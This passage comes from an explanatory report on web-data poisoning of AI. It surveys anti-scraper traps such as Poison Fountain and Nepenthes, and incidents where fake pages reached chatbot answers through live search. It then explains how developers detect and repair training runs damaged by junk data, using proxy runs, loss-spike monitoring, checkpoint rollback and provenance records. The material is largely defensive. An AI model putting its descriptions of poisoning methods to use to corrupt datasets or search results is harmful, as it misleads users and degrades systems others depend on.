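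Poison Fountain is hard to trace because its output constantly varies. A search for one of its invented names or functions will find only the response that contained it, and the phrases that recur across responses are reused from genuine text. Developers therefore need to record where each document came from if they want to remove this material later.

### False answers from live search

Some of the best-known successes of AI poisoning did not involve training. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes a journalist who published a fake ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it, but Claude was not. Despite the article's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the ranking through live search, which looks up web pages while a chatbot is answering a question.

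AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes another case that targeted search. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, with 46,000 followers, got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

Such errors can mislead people immediately, but they don't change the model's parameters, so the operator can fix them by excluding the page from search results. Poisoned training data, by contrast, may require retraining the model. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) points out that deleting the page may not be enough, because a chatbot may keep using a stored copy.

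### How AI companies and crawler operators have responded

AI companies have published very little about these tools. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* cites a May 2024 report by Laxmi Korada, a director at Microsoft. Korada found that all the leading AI companies had developed countermeasures to poisoning but still considered it a serious threat. The report predates all four tools, and no comparable account has followed.

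Silvers's traffic figures suggest that in the first half of 2026 several large crawlers still had no effective limit on how much they fetched from endless sites. Some crawlers also hide what they are. Silvers attributes to Alibaba a stream of requests disguised as visits from Chrome users arriving through Google. Tools that recognise crawlers by name would miss these requests.

Trap operators have adapted in turn. Cloudflare reported that bots had learned to look for hidden links, and it planned to make its maze more realistic. It still offered the service in August 2026, according to its documentation, *AI Labyrinth*. Iocaine uses marked addresses in response to scrapers that use real browsers. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions of its generator between February and June 2026.

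Developers can easily block the addresses that campaigners disclose. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends using these disclosures because they don't depend on what the text looks like. This approach would miss sites whose owners don't disclose them, but it would have covered all 564 documents in the main count.

### The arguments for and against

Many operators defend their traps on grounds of consent. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but nothing forces a crawler to obey. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a large empirical study, found that scrapers obey some directives and ignore others. The operator who used the *Iliad* uses robots.txt to ban all crawlers from the maze, and argues that anyone who respects the ban has nothing to fear.

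Other site owners use traps to protect their servers. AI crawlers can slow a small site down or knock it offline, and its owner pays for the extra capacity. Iocaine's developer presents the tool first as a way to reduce this load. Blocking crawlers is simpler, but Cloudflare argues that it alerts the bot's operator, who then changes tactics. A trap can keep the bot occupied and help identify it.

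Poison Fountain's organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it, according to Futurism. An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that regulation can't stop a technology already available worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons". Nobody has shown that the project works.

A common objection is that the junk also affects people it wasn't aimed at. Poison Fountain's server returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt, so a crawler designed to follow the site's rules can't retrieve them. The Nepenthes developer's own site also leaves its maze open to crawlers. Researchers have confirmed the junk only in Common Crawl and FineWeb, which anyone can use for free. Academics and small developers who rely on these datasets may be less able to clean them than a large AI company.

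Crawling also has public uses unrelated to AI companies. Noble (2026), in Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, points out that journalists use it to investigate discrimination and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old pages. Noble accepts that AI bots strain websites but argues against locking out crawlers in general. The argument applies even more strongly to serving crawlers false pages, because the people running an archive can at least tell from an error message that a page is missing.

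Poisoning could also harm ordinary users. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that it might do more harm in hospitals and banks than in a commercial chatbot, because their systems often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. The concern is reasonable for systems that use web text, but there is no evidence that any of these four tools has caused such harm.

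Critics also object that traps waste energy. The Nepenthes developer told Ars Technica that AI companies would "boil the planet" with or without the tarpit, and that higher costs might push them to ask permission or pay for content. Nobody has shown that traps have changed a company's behaviour, though they could if they cost companies enough. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-written text.

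Traps are easiest to justify when they are meant to protect a server and catch only crawlers that ignore a clear ban. They can do both without false information. Cloudflare's maze wastes a scraper's time with factually accurate pages and keeps those pages out of search results, so it offers much of the same protection with less risk to other people.

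## How is a damaged training run noticed and repaired?

Developers can catch heavy contamination with small test runs before the main run, and they can spot sudden damage in the training logs during it. Both checks can miss a mild, steady decline. The usual repair is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and skip the data that followed it.

### What a proxy run can detect

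To test a suspect source, a developer trains one small model with it and one without it, then compares their held-out losses. But two runs on the same data also finish with different losses if their random seeds differ. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five different seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027, and up to three times that with higher learning rates or smaller batches.

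With k runs on each side, the smallest difference that a developer can reliably detect is about

2.8 × σ × √(2 / k)

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and "reliably" means catching a real difference 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. If σ is 0.0027, one pair of runs can reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.011, and five pairs can detect one as small as about 0.005.

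In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 10% random noise raised the loss of a 160-million-parameter model by 0.023. The table is based on the assumptions that smaller shares of noise raise the loss proportionally less and that results vary between seeds as much as in Ajroldi's model.

| Noise share | Expected rise in loss | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.012 | 1 |
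| 1% | 0.0023 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 0.00023 | about 2,200 |

Noise is therefore easy to detect at a 5% share and practically undetectable at 0.1%. The number of runs needed depends heavily on σ, the standard deviation between runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three different samples of a billion tokens, and σ was 0.0002 in one setting but 0.003 in another. At 0.0002, one pair of runs would be enough to detect 1% noise, but three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

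Developers can also make junk easier to detect by raising its source's share of the data in a proxy run. If a source supplies 2% of the main mix and a tenth of that source is gibberish, the gibberish makes up 0.2% of the main mix but 5% of a proxy run that takes half its tokens from the source. *Olmo 3* tests candidate datasets in half-and-half mixes, which would also concentrate any junk they contain. The source's good text affects the result too, so the fairest comparison for a new crawl of a site is an older crawl of the same site. This method doesn't help if the junk is spread evenly across every source.

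Benchmark scores are much less sensitive than loss. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds could reach 2 points, even at a billion parameters. With that much variation, comparing one pair of runs would reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, often makes small runs more informative.

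Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also helps. They also found that benchmarks whose scores vary a lot between seeds tend to vary a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, so a developer can roughly estimate the noise without paying for extra runs.

### When small runs mislead

Even a clear result in a small model may not hold in a large one. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets and used the ranking at 150 million parameters to predict which of two datasets would produce the better model at a billion. This was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A clean dataset and a slightly contaminated copy of it are more alike than most pairs among those 25, so picking the better one would probably be harder.

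The learning rate can also reverse the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared the DCLM dataset with a version that had stricter limits on repetition. DCLM was better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

reduction in held-out loss ≈ η × a − η² × b / 2

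Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step's direction suits the held-out text, and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In a made-up example, one dataset has a = 3 and b = 20, and another has a = 2 and b = 5. At η = 0.01 the first dataset reduces the loss more (0.029 for the first, 0.020 for the second), but at η = 0.2 the second reduces it more (0.2 for the first, 0.3 for the second).

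Wang and colleagues recommend very low learning rates for proxy runs, about 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between small models and larger, fully tuned ones from below 0.75 to above 0.92. But they trained on each document only once, and they list repeated data as an open problem. A model that learns very slowly would also memorise less and be less likely to diverge, so these runs could miss two of the main ways junk does harm. Developers who use them should also test at the main run's planned learning rate.

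*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports more encouraging results for small models. It used proxy models with 125 million to 760 million parameters to choose training data for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy's choice beat random selection by a wide margin, and the benefit shrank only when the proxy used a quarter or less of the larger model's compute. However, the gap between a proxy and a commercial model is far wider than the gaps tested in the paper.

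Small proxy runs are most likely to miss harm that grows with model size. The number of repeats that does the most harm falls as models grow, so a small proxy can show little damage at a repeat count that would badly damage the main model. A small random sample of the data can also hide the problem, because it includes few of each document's copies. Developers can avoid this by sampling distinct documents and keeping all the copies of each. They can also train proxies of several sizes and check whether the performance gap between clean and suspect data widens as the models grow.

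### Repeated strings in OLMo 2's data

During the main run, developers watch the training loss and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how spikes in both caused problems in training an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. Large spikes in the gradient norm often came shortly before spikes in the loss, and larger models had more of them.

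The team found long strings of repeated text in many of the batches where spikes occurred. For OLMo 2, it therefore removed every document in which the same sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times. The training program also detects such strings as it loads the data and leaves them out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to predict them. In a comparison of two runs, this masking eliminated many but not all of the gradient spikes. It had no effect on a separate problem, a slow rise in the gradient norm.

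Ordinary repetition rules can miss these strings because they measure what share of a document is repetitive, and a row of 32 repeated symbols is less than 1% of the text in a 5,000-token page.

The repeated strings did not always cause spikes. A string might cause one in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. The same string also appeared in batches that caused no spike. A developer therefore can't conclude that a document is harmless from one run without trouble, or that a batch was junk from a spike alone.

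A new way of setting the model's starting parameters also reduced spikes. Walsh and colleagues counted a step as a spike if its value was at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000 steps. In a test designed to provoke spikes, the new method cut the share of steps with gradient norm spikes from 0.40% to 0.03%.

### Harmless and harmful spikes

Most loss spikes need no repair. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the training of an open model with 65 billion parameters, distinguishes benign spikes from malignant ones. A benign spike usually comes with a very large gradient, which gradient clipping scales down. With a limit of 1, a gradient with a norm of 50 is divided by 50, so the bad step barely changes the model. Malignant spikes can last more than 100 steps, and some of the gradients in those steps are small enough to avoid clipping,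 so the damage accumulates.

The K2 team saw two major malignant spikes and went back to an earlier checkpoint both times. They had divided the main stage of training into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after each, so going back one checkpoint repeated at most about 0.3% of that stage. Each checkpoint takes more than 100 gigabytes, so all 360 take at least 36 terabytes. The team did not trace either spike to junk in the data.

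*K2-V2* (2025), which describes a later 70-billion-parameter model from the same project, automated the decision. At every step, the system looks at the most recent stretch of training and restarts from a checkpoint only if two conditions hold:

- The lowest loss in the stretch is above a floor, so the run has not recovered even briefly.
- The highest loss is above a second, higher threshold, so the problem is severe.

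A single bad step does not meet the first condition because the loss soon drops again. Crossing a lower pair of thresholds only alerts the engineers. With any such rule, the system may save a checkpoint after the spike begins but before the alarm goes off, so developers should restore a checkpoint saved before the spike.

Most of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training. Healthy runs also have early spikes, so an early spike is weak evidence of an attack.

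### Does skipping the batch work?

When the loss spiked during the training of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, its developers restarted from an earlier checkpoint and skipped the data around the spike. They thought the spikes occurred when the model trained on particular batches while in a particular state, which fits what the OLMo 2 team later saw.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* suggests that skipping batches with unusually high loss may only postpone the problem. The researchers trained a 162-million-parameter model at a very high learning rate to provoke spikes. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average, they skipped it and restored the optimiser to an earlier state, but more spikes followed. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

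In one loss spike, the token with the highest loss came from an ordinary sentence about a war commemoration. The model had a loss of 610 when completing the word "Commandery", while a uniform guess would have scored about 11. Replacing the token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The text was harmless, and the model's instability caused the high loss. In five pairs of runs on the same data, adding trainable scaling factors to the model's normalisation layers prevented these spikes.

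### Optimisers that resist spikes

Since data filters can't prevent every loss spike, developers also try to make training less sensitive to bad batches. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* found that lowering Adam's β₂ setting consistently made spikes rarer in a language model.

Ordinary clipping shrinks the whole model's update even when only one part has a gradient spike. If one layer's gradient has a norm of 100 and the rest have a combined norm of 1, clipping the total to 1 makes every layer's update about 100 times smaller. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes OPAL, a system in which AI agents adjust the optimiser during training. In one image-generation run, an agent traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to a single component. It then gave each group of parameters its own limit, based on that group's recent gradients, so that a spike in one group no longer shrank the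 updates to the others.

*Reactive Optimizers* also tested bursts of junk by inserting four stretches of random images and labels into the training of a small image classifier. The first two lowered OPAL's accuracy by 50 and 66 points, about as much as they lowered that of ordinary optimisers. The system then added a gate that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean batches. This kind of gate suits random noise, which is hard to predict and so has a high loss. It would let repeated documents through, because their loss is low, and it might hold back a batch of good text in a rare language.

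### Tracing a bad step to its source

A training log gives only a step number, so an engineer has to trace that step back to its documents. If a batch has B sequences and the steps count from zero, step s uses positions s × B to (s + 1) × B − 1 in the shuffled order. With 1,024 sequences per batch, step 50,000 uses positions 51,200,000 to 51,201,023. The shuffle record shows which stored sequences were in those positions, an index links the sequences to documents, and each document's record gives its web address.

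*TokenSmith* (Khan, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool for inspecting and editing datasets in the format of Megatron-LM, a widely used training library. The tool retrieves the text used at a given training step, searches the rest of the data for a phrase from that text, and can edit the tokenised data directly. Without such a tool, changing a few documents can mean tokenising the whole dataset again, which can take more than a day for 500 billion tokens. At that speed, Olmo 3's mix would take about 12 days.

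Once the batch is found, the engineer still has to work out which of its documents, if any, caused the spike. A batch for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model holds about 4.2 million tokens, or roughly 3,300 web pages of average length. The engineer can load the last checkpoint before the spike, measure the loss and gradient for each document, and inspect the documents with the most extreme values. Replaying the same steps with and without those documents then shows whether they contributed to the spike. If the spike disappears even when the data is unchanged, a hardware fault becomes more likely.

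None of this works unless the developer kept the right records from the beginning:

- **For each document:** a permanent identifier, the web address, the crawl it came from, a hash of the text, its filter scores and its number of copies.
- **For each dataset version:** a fixed list of files with their hashes, the mixing weights, and the version of every filter and parser.
- **For each run:** the dataset version, the random seed, the batch size, and checkpoints that include the optimiser's state and the position in the data.

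At 200 bytes each, records for the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix would take 630 gigabytes, about as much as six of K2's checkpoints. Liu and colleagues went further and released the exact sequence of training data, divided to match the checkpoints, so outsiders can see which data the model trained on between any two checkpoints.

### What each repair costs

| Repair | Main cost | Main weakness |
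|---|---|---|
| Skip or mask the bad data | Almost no compute | Spikes may return |
| Go back to a checkpoint | All training since that checkpoint | Useless if the checkpoint is already damaged |
| Remove the source and continue | Editing the dataset | Earlier damage may remain |
| Train again from the beginning | All the compute used so far | Pointless unless the developer has found the cause |

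Going back to a checkpoint works well for a burst of junk, but poorly for a bad source mixed in from the start. The K2 team gave every chunk nearly the same mix of sources, which kept training consistent. But in a run organised that way, every checkpoint has already been trained on every source.

The developer must then choose between continuing without the source and starting again. Suppose the run is 60% complete and a third of the compute so far was wasted, as in the worst case that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured. The loss is 20% of the planned compute. Starting again would waste the full 60%, so removing the source and training for longer takes less compute. This assumes that the model recovers as if it had trained for less time. Hernandez and colleagues found that some damage from repeated text outlasted further training, so a developer should test the recovery on a short stretch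 of training before committing to this option.

### Decline without a spike

Gradual damage is the hardest to notice because no single step looks wrong. The loss keeps falling, only slightly less than it would have on clean data, and the developer has no clean run of the same size for comparison. Repeated documents can even make the training loss look better.

The developer can use smaller clean runs to forecast what the loss should be. A forecast accurate to about 0.015, like the curve Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, would be accurate enough to detect the rise of about 0.08 that heavy repetition caused in their largest model, but not the rise of 0.002 that 1% random noise might cause. A forecast for a much larger model would be less accurate.

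A loss above the forecast can also have a numerical cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes "time-bomb" failures, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then steadily gets worse. One appeared in a 404-million-parameter model trained for 12 times the usual length. Filtering the data would have removed good text without fixing the fault. The researchers prevented such failures by using a simpler optimiser for the model's output layer, or by calculating that layer at higher numerical precision.

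The held-out text needs protection too. If it comes from the same crawl as the training data, it may contain the same junk, and a model that has learned to predict junk will score well on it. It is better to use text from trusted sources, collected before the suspect crawl, and to score categories such as code, tables and less common languages separately, because an average can hide a decline in one of them.

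A developer who suspects a particular source can check it most directly by training two short branches from the current checkpoint, one with the source and one without. This tests the full-sized model, so it avoids the main weakness of proxy runs. Two branches of 10 billion tokens each would add about 0.3% to the compute used by a run like Olmo 3's. But the branches measure only the harm the source does from then on, and both inherit any damage already in the checkpoint.
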